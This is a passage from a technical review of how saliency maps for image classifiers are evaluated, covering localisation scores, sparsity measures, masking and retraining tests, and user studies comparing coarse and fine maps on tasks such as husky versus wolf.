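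The pointing game is more neutral, because a map doesn't have to cover the object to score a hit. Zhang and colleagues also slightly blurred the gradient maps, which tend to be sparse and noisy, and extended the target by 15 pixels because the class activation maps had only 7 cells along their shorter side. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, class activation maps from GoogLeNet then scored 80.8 per cent and gradient maps 79.3, compared with 69.5 for always pointing at the centre of the image.

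Scoring maps by boxes can favour scattered pixels. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each method, gradient maps put the box in the wrong place for 41.6 per cent of ImageNet images and class activation maps for 48.1 per cent. A box drawn around scattered specks includes the space between them, as it did for map B. But the test still favours maps that span the whole object. The contrastive version of Zhang and colleagues' own method mostly marked the parts that distinguish the chosen class from the others. With GoogLeNet, it had the best pointing score, 85.1 per cent, but a box error of 57.0 per cent, while the ordinary version had a pointing score of 79.3 per cent and a box error of 38.7 per cent. Someone who wants to know why a classifier confused two breeds of dog might well learn more from the contrastive map.

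High scores may also reflect an easy target. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The boxes around the objects were so large that a random point landed inside one about 60 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three of the networks. They then measured the share of each map's weight that fell inside the object's exact outline (the energy-based pointing game). On those three networks Grad-CAM's share was between 0.51 and 0.60, while a random map would average 0.18. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM tied at 0.58 with VarGrad, a pixel-level method that records how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

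In the 4 by 4 example, the share is 0.8 for map A and 0.4 for map B. Unlike intersection over union, this score does not require the map to cover the object, so a map whose only bright pixel is on the object would score 1. It penalises coarse maps for spilling over the outline. Nishankar and colleagues interpret their results as showing that no method localises objects well. But the classifiers may have used the surroundings, in which case some of the weight outside the outline would be correct, and the score cannot distinguish this from misplaced weight.

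### The assumption behind the outline

The pointing game, intersection over union and weakly supervised localisation all assume that a map for a label should highlight a region that overlaps the box a person drew for that class (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*). This is reasonable if the aim is to find objects, but in error diagnosis we don't yet know whether the classifier uses the object. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph without using the classifier would score very well on these measures, but would never reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

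*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the problem as confusing plausibility, which is agreement with human annotations, with faithfulness. A map can overlap perfectly with the annotations and still be unfaithful. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that the misses in a pointing game are arguably the most insightful, since they suggest that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. For example, the evaluator would count Map B's miss against the map, even though someone debugging the classifier would start from that miss.

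Localisation is also hard to score on misclassified images, because a dataset's boxes mark the true class. When a classifier labels a husky "wolf", there is no wolf to put a box around. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed their localisation scores only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Bhusal and colleagues used measures of sparsity, stability and faithfulness, which need no outline, but they too averaged them over 1,000 images that all their networks had classified correctly. Maps for misclassified images may differ from the ones these averages cover.

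### Outlines around a known cue

Outline scores are still informative when researchers know which cue the classifier uses. They can plant a cue, for example by adding a small mark to every training image of one class. If removing the mark from a test image changes the output, the classifier is using the mark, and a good map should highlight it. The researchers then draw the outline around the mark instead of the object. In the 4 by 4 example, the outline moves to the top left cell and the ranking reverses.

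| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, object as target | hit | miss |
| Overlap with the object | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Share of weight on the object | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pointing game, cue as target | miss | hit |
| Overlap with the cue | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of weight on the cue | 0 | 0.6 |

Checking that the classifier uses the planted mark is essential, because a correct map should not highlight an unused mark. Small marks also favour fine maps, and large marks favour broad ones, so a result from one mark may not hold for another.

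When the cue is unknown, a human-drawn outline can still help alongside a second test. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with an "alteration game", which checks whether the regions marked by the map affect the classifier's output, regardless of what a person would have marked. A map that fails the pointing game but passes the alteration game suggests that the classifier has learned an effective but counterintuitive cue.

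*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another test that uses a known shortcut. Researchers mark image regions that should be irrelevant, then penalise the classifier during training when its saliency maps give those regions weight. If the classifier stops relying on the shortcut, the maps carried useful information about it. This tests whether a training procedure can use the maps to repair a model, so the maps could pass even if a person could not interpret them.

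### Simplicity

Simplicity measures need no outline. The Gini index of sparsity is the most common one in work on gradient maps. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to the absolute values of the pixel scores, so that strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it. The index is 0.65 for map A and 0.89 for map B.

Entropy measures the opposite quality, the spread of the weight. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total, the entropy in bits is

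$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where pixels without weight contribute nothing. It is 0 when one pixel has all the weight and 4 when 16 cells have equal shares. Map A has an entropy of 2.72 and map B one of 0.97, so B is simpler on this measure too.

The map that shows the fault scores better on both measures, but only by coincidence, because neither measure uses the position of the weight. If map B's strongest cell moved to the bottom right corner, its Gini index and entropy would stay the same, although the map would point to a cell that the classifier ignores.

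The size of a compressed image file depends on the image's layout. Colin and colleagues saved each map as a JPEG and used the file size to approximate its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. JPEG compression uses fewer bytes for smooth areas than for fine detail, so a smooth Grad-CAM patch produces a smaller file than scattered specks do. A map of 400 isolated bright pixels is therefore simple by the Gini index but complex by file size. This means that a preference for simpler explanations can favour either kind of map, depending on which measure the evaluator picks.

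Even the Gini index does not always favour pixel-level methods. On ResNet50, Nishankar and colleagues found averages of 0.76 for LIME, which scores superpixels, 0.60 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for gradient maps and 0.34 for SmoothGrad. They warn that the index reflects resolution as well as concentration, so a coarse method may look selective only because its units are large. But enlarging a 7 by 7 map by repeating each cell does not change the index, so resolution cannot fully explain these differences. Grad-CAM also sets negative cells to zero, which probably raises its index, whereas few pixels in a gradient map are exactly zero.

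A map can also get a high sparsity index by leaving out relevant evidence. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that explanations of why a classifier chose one class and not another should be sparse when the classes are similar, because only a few features separate them. But integrated gradients with a zero baseline also achieved high sparsity, and the paper suggests that this may be partly because the method hid key features.

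Researchers often assume that sparsity and understanding are linked. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) describe maps with a higher calculated index as more comprehensible and human-friendly, but they did not test whether people understood those maps better.

### Predicting the classifier

Colin and colleagues measure understanding by asking people to predict what the classifier will do. Participants study some images together with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then see new images and predict the output for each. The score for a method is

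$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without them. If people are right 80 per cent of the time after seeing maps and 64 per cent without, the score is 1.25. The true label does not appear in the formula. A participant who expects the classifier to call a husky "wolf" is right if it does so.

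Each participant went through three rounds, with five training images and seven test images in each. Colin and colleagues combined the rounds into one Utility score, the area under the curve of Utility-$K$, scaled so that training without maps scores 1. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another type. During the test, participants could look back at the training examples, which reduced the role of memory. A control group received maps of what stands out to the human eye, computed without the classifier, in case any heatmap made people pay closer attention.

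Colin and colleagues withheld the explanations during the test because a map can give away the answer. Suppose a method lit up the left half of the image whenever the classifier output "wolf" and the right half whenever it output "husky". With these maps, participants could predict every output while knowing nothing about the snow. Without the maps, participants have to apply a rule they learned from earlier images, which is close to what someone looking for a shortcut needs to do.

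The test images must also include cases where the rules the classifier might be using give different predictions. If every wolf stands on snow and no husky does, a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the snow make the same predictions, so a misleading map doesn't lower a participant's score. In the husky and fox tasks, Colin and colleagues therefore showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, so that participants who simply named the animal would do poorly.

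The measure is not designed to favour broad or fine maps. To score well, a map has to be faithful enough to convey the right rule and clear enough for a person to notice it. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because the baseline limits how high they can go. If people without maps are already right 80 per cent of the time, even perfect prediction gives a score of only 1.25, the same as an improvement from 64 to 80 per cent. The experiments also take more effort than computing automatic scores, although they cost only about 50 dollars per method and task.

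### Accepting a label and naming a cue

A doctor checking one prediction sees the map while deciding. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar situation with 320 lay participants and 11 experts. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's most likely label and its confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. In this task it does not matter if a map reveals the classifier's output, because the participant already has it.

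Overall accuracy in such a task can be misleading. The classifier was right on about 73 per cent of ImageNet images, so a participant who accepted every label in an ordinary sample would be equally accurate but catch no errors. Nguyen and colleagues showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers on unaltered photographs, then weighted the results by how often each type of image occurs in practice. The most relevant figures for diagnosis are the share of wrong labels that people reject and the share of right labels that they reject by mistake. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object and does not use the classifier. If Grad-CAM maps help no more than these, the benefit may come from directing attention to the object rather than from revealing anything about the classifier.

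Participants' prior knowledge also affects the result. Someone who recognises a husky can reject the label "wolf" without a saliency map. Nguyen and colleagues gave participants a short definition and three examples of the predicted class, and estimated that already knowing the class still accounted for 1 to 6 per cent of accuracy.

People can reject a label without knowing why it is wrong. The most direct way to test whether they have found the misleading cue is to ask them to name it. Colin and colleagues describe a study that used artificial images so that the researchers knew which attributes biased the classifier and could check whether participants identified them. This test requires a known cue, and the way the question is asked can suggest the answer. A participant who has to choose from a list that includes "snow" may pick it because relying on snow sounds like a typical classifier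 mistake. A careful experiment would also include classifiers that do not rely on a misleading cue, to see how often participants report one anyway.

### Ratings of trust and clarity

In the simplest human study, people say which maps they find clear, sufficient or trustworthy. The 65 participants in Bhusal and colleagues' study gave ratings of this kind. Ratings can show whether people would want to use a method, but a viewer who does not know the cue cannot tell whether the map shows it. In the 4 by 4 example, many people would probably prefer map A, because it marks the object neatly and seems to confirm that the classifier works. Map B looks wrong because it shows the classifier's mistake.

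Researchers can use trust ratings to judge whether an explanation helps with diagnosis only if they know whether the classifier deserves trust. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the husky classifier before and after seeing explanations. The classifier was deliberately faulty, so a fall in trust counted as a success. If they had asked only which explanation inspired more trust, a map that hid the snow might have scored higher than one that showed it.

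The explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them perform best, and good automatic scores don't guarantee either preference or performance. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, for example, localisation scores were at best weakly related to how well people judged the classifier's labels.

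## What do masking experiments show about the pixels a classifier needs?

A masking experiment hides or keeps chosen parts of an image and records how the classifier's output changes, so it needs no human outline. In the deletion test, the evaluator ranks the pixels by their score in the map, hides them from the highest to the lowest, and notes the confidence in the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the pixels in the same order. Let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the image without its $k$ top-ranked pixels and $x_k$ the image with only those pixels visible. The two scores are the average heights of the resulting curves, usually called the area under the curve:

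$$D=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c(x_{\setminus k}),\qquad I=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c(x_k).$$

A good map has a low deletion score, because hiding its top pixels soon destroys the prediction, and a high insertion score, because revealing just a few of them restores it.

In the 4 by 4 example, the classifier relies only on the top left cell, which is background. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 when this cell is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, regardless of the other cells. Map B gives this cell its highest score, so the deletion test removes it first, and the confidence falls to 0.2 and stays there. Map A, which marks the object, gives a score of zero to this cell and seven others. If the test removes these eight in random order, it reaches the top left cell at step 12.5 on average.

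| Order of the cells | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Map B | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Map B does better on both tests, although map A scored better on overlap with the object. Map A does worse than a random order because it ranks eight irrelevant cells ahead of the one that matters. Map B wrongly gives weight to an object cell, but this does not lower its scores, because the tests use only the order of the cells and the confidence has already fallen by the time that cell disappears. A good deletion score therefore does not show that every cell a map marks is relevant.

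The two tests can also disagree, because deletion measures whether the marked pixels are necessary and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. Suppose the bottom right cell contains the same cue as the top left cell, and either one is enough to keep the confidence at 0.9. A map that marks only the top left cell still has a perfect insertion score, but hiding that cell no longer changes the confidence.

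### When several regions are each enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for the smallest regions that are enough. They divided each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into 49 patches, 7 by 7, and tested a VGG network on combinations of them. A set of patches $S$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$p_c(x_S)\ge 0.9\,p_c(x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_c(x_{S\setminus\{j\}})<0.9\,p_c(x)\ \text{ for every patch } j \text{ in } S.$$

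A region is sufficient if it reaches at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence for the whole image. For example, if that confidence is 0.6, the region must reach 0.54.

There are more than 8 billion ways to choose 10 patches from 49, so Shitole and colleagues used a beam search. It starts with the few patches that a saliency map ranks highest, tries adding other highly ranked patches to each, and keeps the sets that give the highest classifier confidence. It repeats this until the sets reach the threshold.

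About 80 per cent of the images had a sufficient explanation of 10 patches or fewer, a fifth of the picture. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS chose the patches directly, 10 patches were enough for only about 50 per cent. So for roughly three images in ten, a sufficient region of that size existed, but the map's 10 highest-ranked patches did not contain it. One possible reason is that a map scores patches individually, while a sufficient region needs patches that work together. The two highest-ranked patches may contain the same evidence. The comparison does not settle whether coarse or fine maps are better, because each image was divided into only 49 patches, so any finer detail in an I-GOS map was of little use.

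Many images also seemed to have more than one explanation. For a photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each made the network confident of the right answer. With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image if no two may share a patch, and 4.51 if they may share one. These averages do not fit the paper's own breakdown, in which 79 per cent of images have only one explanation when sharing is not allowed, which would put the average without sharing nearer 1.2. Some images clearly have several separate explanations, but it is uncertain how common they are.

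A single map cannot show how such regions combine. Suppose one classifier gives "wolf" a score of 1 if either the snow or the dog's ears are visible, and another gives it a score of 1 only if both are. For both classifiers, the snow and the ears each have a Shapley value of 0.5, so the two maps look the same at any resolution even though the faults are different. If someone crops out the snow, the first classifier still predicts "wolf", and they may wrongly conclude that snow never mattered. A coarse map may merge the two regions into one patch, and a method that searches for the smallest sufficient mask may show the ears and leave out the snow.

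Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, address this by giving each patch several numbers. They measure how much the patch improves the classifier's prediction when they add it to different sets of visible patches. If $\pi_i$ is the gain from patch $i$ alone, $U_i$ the smallest gain in any set and $L_i^{\max}$ the largest, then its redundancy and synergy are

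$$R_i=\pi_i-U_i,\qquad S_i=L_i^{\max}-\pi_i.$$

In the either-or classifier, the snow adds 1 by itself and nothing once the ears are visible, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. In the classifier that needs both, the snow adds nothing by itself and 1 with the ears, so the values are reversed. An image with 196 patches has far too many sets of patches to test them all, so the true smallest gain may be lower than the estimate. Shitole and colleagues instead drew several sufficient regions as a graph and tested the graphs with users.

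### Pixel subsets that people cannot read

A classifier may need much less than a recognisable patch. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar search over single pixels. Their algorithm starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, replacing it with the average value over all images. For CIFAR-10 images that three kinds of convolutional network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels, or about 50 of 1,024, were enough on average to keep the confidence at or above that level.

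Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5 per cent of each test image and showed some of the results to four people. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Who classified what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet20, whole images | 92.5% |
| ResNet20, the selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| ResNet20, a random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| People, whole images (earlier study) | about 94% |
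| People, the selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

The participants saw 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. On average, the networks were slightly more confident when given only the selected pixels than when given the whole images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier is highly confident in a class based on parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

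The algorithm tries a huge number of masks and keeps whatever preserves the network's confidence, so it may find quirks in how the network responds to nearly blank images. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks from scratch on the selected pixels alone. These networks reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on the selected pixels of new images, while networks trained on random pixels reached 50.3 per cent. The selected pixels thus contain information that carries over to new images. This does not fully resolve the concern, because the pixels were chosen to preserve the original network's predictions, and the positions of the visible pixels may reveal those predictions to a new network.

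The subsets were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different starting weights, reached only 25.8 per cent on them. This specificity is useful for diagnosing one particular classifier, but one would also expect it if the search exploited each network's weaknesses.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9 per cent of an image's pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it. They included bamboo for a giant panda and sky for a traffic light. A person can name these cues and act on them, even though few pixels are marked.

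The pixels also clustered along the borders of the images, which Carter and colleagues take as evidence that the network relies on backgrounds. Part of this pattern may come from the search algorithm. ImageNet images are too large for the pixel-by-pixel algorithm, so Carter and colleagues used a faster one based on gradients, which also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. In the ResNet20 results, a cluster along the bottom border came from how the pixel-by-pixel algorithm broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset was sufficient when tested on the network, whichever algorithm found it.

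Carter and colleagues argue that an unreadable subset of pixels is an accurate explanation of a bad classifier. If a model relies on meaningless patterns, they say, a faithful method should show them, and a method designed to match human expectations may make a faulty model look sound. They are right about this, but a sufficient subset does not prove that the classifier relied on those pixels when given the whole image, because the whole airplane may also be sufficient. The subset does show that the model will label 50 scattered pixels as an airplane with high confidence. A saliency map that neatly highlighted the airplane would not reveal this fault.

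The subset is much less useful for finding a cue, because nobody can say what its pixels have in common. Its size may be more informative than its layout. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, although their lower confidence should have made the subsets larger. When Carter and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the subsets grew. ResNet20's accuracy rose from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent on corrupted images and fell from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent on uncorrupted ones. Small subsets therefore seem to be linked to misclassification and to lower accuracy on corrupted images.

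### How the filling affects the result

The classifier also responds to whatever replaces the hidden pixels. A convolutional network cannot skip part of its input, so the evaluator has to fill the gap with black, an average colour, noise or a blurred copy. A black square adds four sharp edges to the photograph, and the training data may not have included any such images.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of blacking out patches 16 pixels wide in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whichever patches were removed. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. A vision transformer can leave the hidden patches out of its input, and when it did, it usually kept its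 original answer or changed to a related one.

The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked patches at random and by applying LIME to a ResNet-50, a second ResNet-50 and a transformer. Removing the top patches changed the first ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate whichever ranking they used. On the transformer, removing the top patches from its own LIME ranking clearly had the most effect, and removing random patches had little. The bias also affects explanation methods that work by masking. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the first ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top patches agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

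Artificial edges probably improve a sparse map's score in a deletion test. Isolated pixels have far more border than a block of the same area, so blacking them out disturbs the image more, and the classifier's confidence may fall quickly even if the map has marked nothing important. In an insertion test, the same edges lower a sparse map's score, because a few bright points on black look nothing like a photograph.

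Blurred filling should favour blocks over single pixels in a deletion test. When a single pixel is blurred, its intact neighbours still show most of what was there, but blurring a large block removes texture that the surrounding pixels can't replace. Shitole and colleagues used blur to avoid creating false boundaries, and also rounded the corners of their patches.

Leaving patches out of a transformer's input avoids the filling problem, but it can only remove whole patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, the test cannot show whether a leaf vein 4 pixels wide matters by itself. So although this method is the least affected by artificial edges, it cannot test the main claim of fine maps.

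### Retraining on masked images

Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain, or ROAR. The evaluator chooses a saliency method and a share of pixels, say 30 per cent, and replaces that share of each training and test image, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, with a constant value. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered images. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the map marked information that the remaining pixels could not supply. The test takes a lot of computation because each method and each share needs its own networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet because testing eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, meant training 120 networks.

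In that comparison, Grad-CAM and two versions of the paper's own method did best, and integrated gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern. Removing up to 70 per cent of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients did not reduce the accuracy of a retrained network. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than the fine-grained method the paper proposes, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

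Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the classifier, so part of the ROAR score may reflect smoothness itself. Smoothing may also reduce noise in the ranking, in which case some of the improvement is genuine. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) supports the first explanation, reporting a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related benchmark, ROAD.

A plausible explanation is that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a network can learn to work around scattered gaps. Networks that Carter and colleagues trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels still reached about 50 per cent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. Removing a whole block also removes the neighbours of the pixels inside it. ROAR therefore probably gives better scores to maps that mark blocks, while deletion with black filling probably gives better scores to maps that mark scattered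 pixels.

A more basic problem for error diagnosis, which *GANMEX* points out, is that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which features a given classifier uses. In the husky example, suppose a correct map marks the snow and the evaluator greys it out. A new network can learn the animals' faces and remain accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. If a wrong map marks the animals instead, the new network can learn the snow and also remain accurate, so the test cannot distinguish the two maps. The original ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are removed.

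Jain and colleagues used a form of retraining that takes less compute. They trained one ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, then used it to test every ranking. The four rankings now gave different results, and the ranking from LIME applied to the retrained network came first. But the retrained network is not the classifier one wants to diagnose, and Carter and colleagues' experiment with hidden pixels suggests that such training can also change how many pixels a network needs.

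### Comparisons with a random map

Masking does some damage wherever it falls, so a map's score means little without a random map for comparison. Aghilar and colleagues included one when they tested methods on 880 chest X-rays with boxes around the abnormalities. Their own method, with a 14 by 14 grid, had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.269. Integrated gradients scored 0.294, the random map 0.309, the gradient map 0.315 and Grad-CAM 0.332. The gradient map, a standard fine map, and Grad-CAM, a standard coarse one, therefore did slightly worse than the random map. Yet in the pointing game, the gradient map hit the box in 43 per cent of images and Grad-CAM in 27 per cent, against 3 per cent for the random map. The network may have relied on areas outside the boxes, or the deletion score may have mostly measured the damage from masking.

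Aghilar and colleagues also compared grids of 4 by 4, 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 patches on a subset of the X-rays. Finer grids agreed better with the boxes, while the deletion results followed the same general trend as in the main experiment. They conclude that coarse patches are better suited to deletion tests than to precise localisation. They report no score for each grid, so the size of the effect is unknown. On a 224 by 224 image, the patches would be 56, 32 and 16 pixels wide. Even the finest grid is therefore fairly coarse, and the comparison provides little evidence about maps of single pixels.

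Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared 17 maps with a random one, using a classifier that separates real photographs in product reviews from AI-generated ones. They measured the average drop in the classifier's score as they blurred the top-ranked patches, then subtracted the drop for the random map. All the maps used the same patch layout, so a sparse map could not gain by creating more edges. The table gives this difference for some of the methods. An asterisk marks results indistinguishable from zero in this experiment.

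| Method | 200 photographs with an AI edit | 60 fully generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Blurring one superpixel at a time | +0.135 | +0.037* |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to a transformer | +0.006* | −0.042 |

Twelve of the 17 maps beat the random one on edited photographs, and eight did on generated images. No variant of Grad-CAM had a clear advantage on either set, while two pixel-level gradient methods did on both. This is some of the clearest evidence from masking in favour of fine maps, but the task is unusual because the signs of AI generation are subtle textures spread over the whole picture. There may be no compact region for a coarse map to find, so the result may not hold for a classifier that relies on a snowfield. Occlusion also had a built-in advantage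 because it makes its maps by hiding patches, much as the test does.

The ranking also depended on the classifier. An earlier version of the detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on that version. The detector's output hardly varied, so there was little for any map to explain. When Kuturin and colleagues filled masked areas with an average colour instead of blur in tests of this earlier detector, the advantage of their superpixel methods changed sign. They therefore recommend using more than one kind of filling. Anyone choosing a map by its deletion score would also need to run the test on the classifier they want to diagnose.

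## What happens when people get coarse and fine maps of the same classifier?

Unlike masking experiments, the prediction experiments of Colin and colleagues test whether a person learns anything from a map. They also allow a direct comparison of coarse and fine maps of the same classifier.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid jobs, but analysed only the 723 people across three tasks who passed every check. In a practice session, participants had to use maps to work out a simplified classifier's rule and apply it without a mistake. They then had to answer every question about the instructions correctly. Each later test also included one image from the training phase, which they had to answer correctly while its answer was still on the screen. The results therefore describe attentive people who had shown they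 could read a saliency map, and less careful people might get less from the same maps.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw maps from a different method with every training image, one saw no maps, and one saw control maps computed without the classifier. Two of the six methods, Grad-CAM and occlusion with patches a tenth of the image wide, make coarse maps. The other four score single pixels: gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Over the three rounds, everyone studied 15 training images and predicted the classifier's output for 21 others without a map.

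The first task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. The second used a classifier of leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Leaf shape does not separate these families, so lay participants were unlikely to find the answer without help. The third used an ordinary ResNet50 and two species it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox.

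The table gives the Utility scores, where 1 means no benefit over having no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
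| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky task, people without maps predicted about 13 of the 21 test images correctly. Those who had studied gradient maps got about 14 right, and those who had studied Grad-CAM maps got about 17. The Grad-CAM group got 78 per cent right after the first five training images. The gradient group started at 54 per cent, slightly below the group without maps, but reached 73 per cent in the third round, when the group without maps was at 63. Some participants may therefore have learned, after more examples, to see the snow in the specks of the gradient maps. The Utility score combines all three rounds, so it does not show this improvement.

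Gradient maps ranked last in the other task but tied with SmoothGrad for first place on leaves. SmoothGrad was the only one of the six methods with a significant benefit in both tasks, and Colin and colleagues consider it the most useful overall.

They also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data support this only weakly. The control group did slightly worse than the group without maps on huskies and foxes but slightly better on leaves, and they report no significant difference between the two groups. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of saliency maps, offers some support. It lists two experiments by Ray and colleagues in which people predicted which image a question-answering system would pick. In one, maps helped only when they were excellent. In the other, good maps made no difference and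 bad ones did harm.

### Does the best map match the size of the cue?

Colin and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the size of the cue. They say gradient maps break up the large snowfield and coarse maps blur the thin veins. The SmoothGrad results fit this explanation. Averaging away the specks raised the score from 1.06 to 1.20 when the cue was large, but made no difference on leaves, where a plain gradient map already looked fairly clean.

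However, the leaf results are only weak evidence for the second half of the explanation. People who had studied gradient maps were right 84.8 per cent of the time and those who had studied Grad-CAM maps 82.6 per cent, a difference of less than half an image out of 21. Even if every answer were statistically independent, two groups of 30 would typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance alone. The 17-point difference in the husky task is far too large to explain by chance.

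The asterisks can also mislead. On leaves, integrated gradients scored 1.11 and Grad-CAM scored 1.10, and the two groups' accuracies differed by less than one point, but only integrated gradients had a significant benefit. Colin and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups and corrects for the number of comparisons, but they report only the comparisons with the group that had no maps, so they give no direct test of whether fine maps beat coarse ones on leaves.

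The tasks also left different room for improvement, because people without maps were right 62 per cent of the time on huskies and wolves and 75 per cent on leaves. Dividing each group's gain by the largest possible gain is one way to adjust for this. With Grad-CAM, for example, accuracy in the husky task rose by 21 of a possible 38 points, or 54 per cent.

| Map | Share of the possible gain, husky or wolf | Share of the possible gain, leaves |
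|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54% | 30% |
| SmoothGrad | 32% | 40% |
| Gradient map | 10% | 39% |

The gradient map's share nearly quadrupled between the tasks, while Grad-CAM's fell by a little under half. This fits the idea that fine maps work less well when the cue is large and coarse maps work less well when it is small, but Grad-CAM still helped somewhat on leaves. A patch too wide to isolate a vein may still direct a person to the part of the leaf where the veins differ, and they can find the detail in the photograph. A scattered map of a snowfield is harder to use because the viewer first has to realise that the specks belong together.

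Pixel-level resolution is not enough to make a map useful for fine cues. Gradient times input scores single pixels, as a gradient map does, but it was the least useful of the six methods on leaves, with a score of 1.05. Edges carried over from the photograph might hide the useful part of the gradient.

Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps of leaves may also take people longer to use, but the evidence is mixed. After the first round, the Grad-CAM group scored 81.9 per cent and the gradient group 83.2, so neither learned noticeably faster. Occlusion, the other coarse method, clearly lagged behind gradient maps, at 78.8. The Grad-CAM group also spent the least time on the leaf task, averaging 155 seconds compared with 213 for gradient maps and 229 for occlusion. Across all three tasks, Colin and colleagues found no link between how long people took and how useful the map was.

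A more basic weakness is that the experiment has only one task for each cue size. Snow and leaf veins differ in size, but the two tasks also used different classifiers and different kinds of picture, and wolves are more familiar to most people than leaves of the Celastraceae. Any of these differences could have changed which map worked best. The leaf task's cue is also less certain, since Colin and colleagues say only that the classifier seems to rely on the margin or the veins. If this impression came from the maps, it is not independent evidence of which maps are correct.

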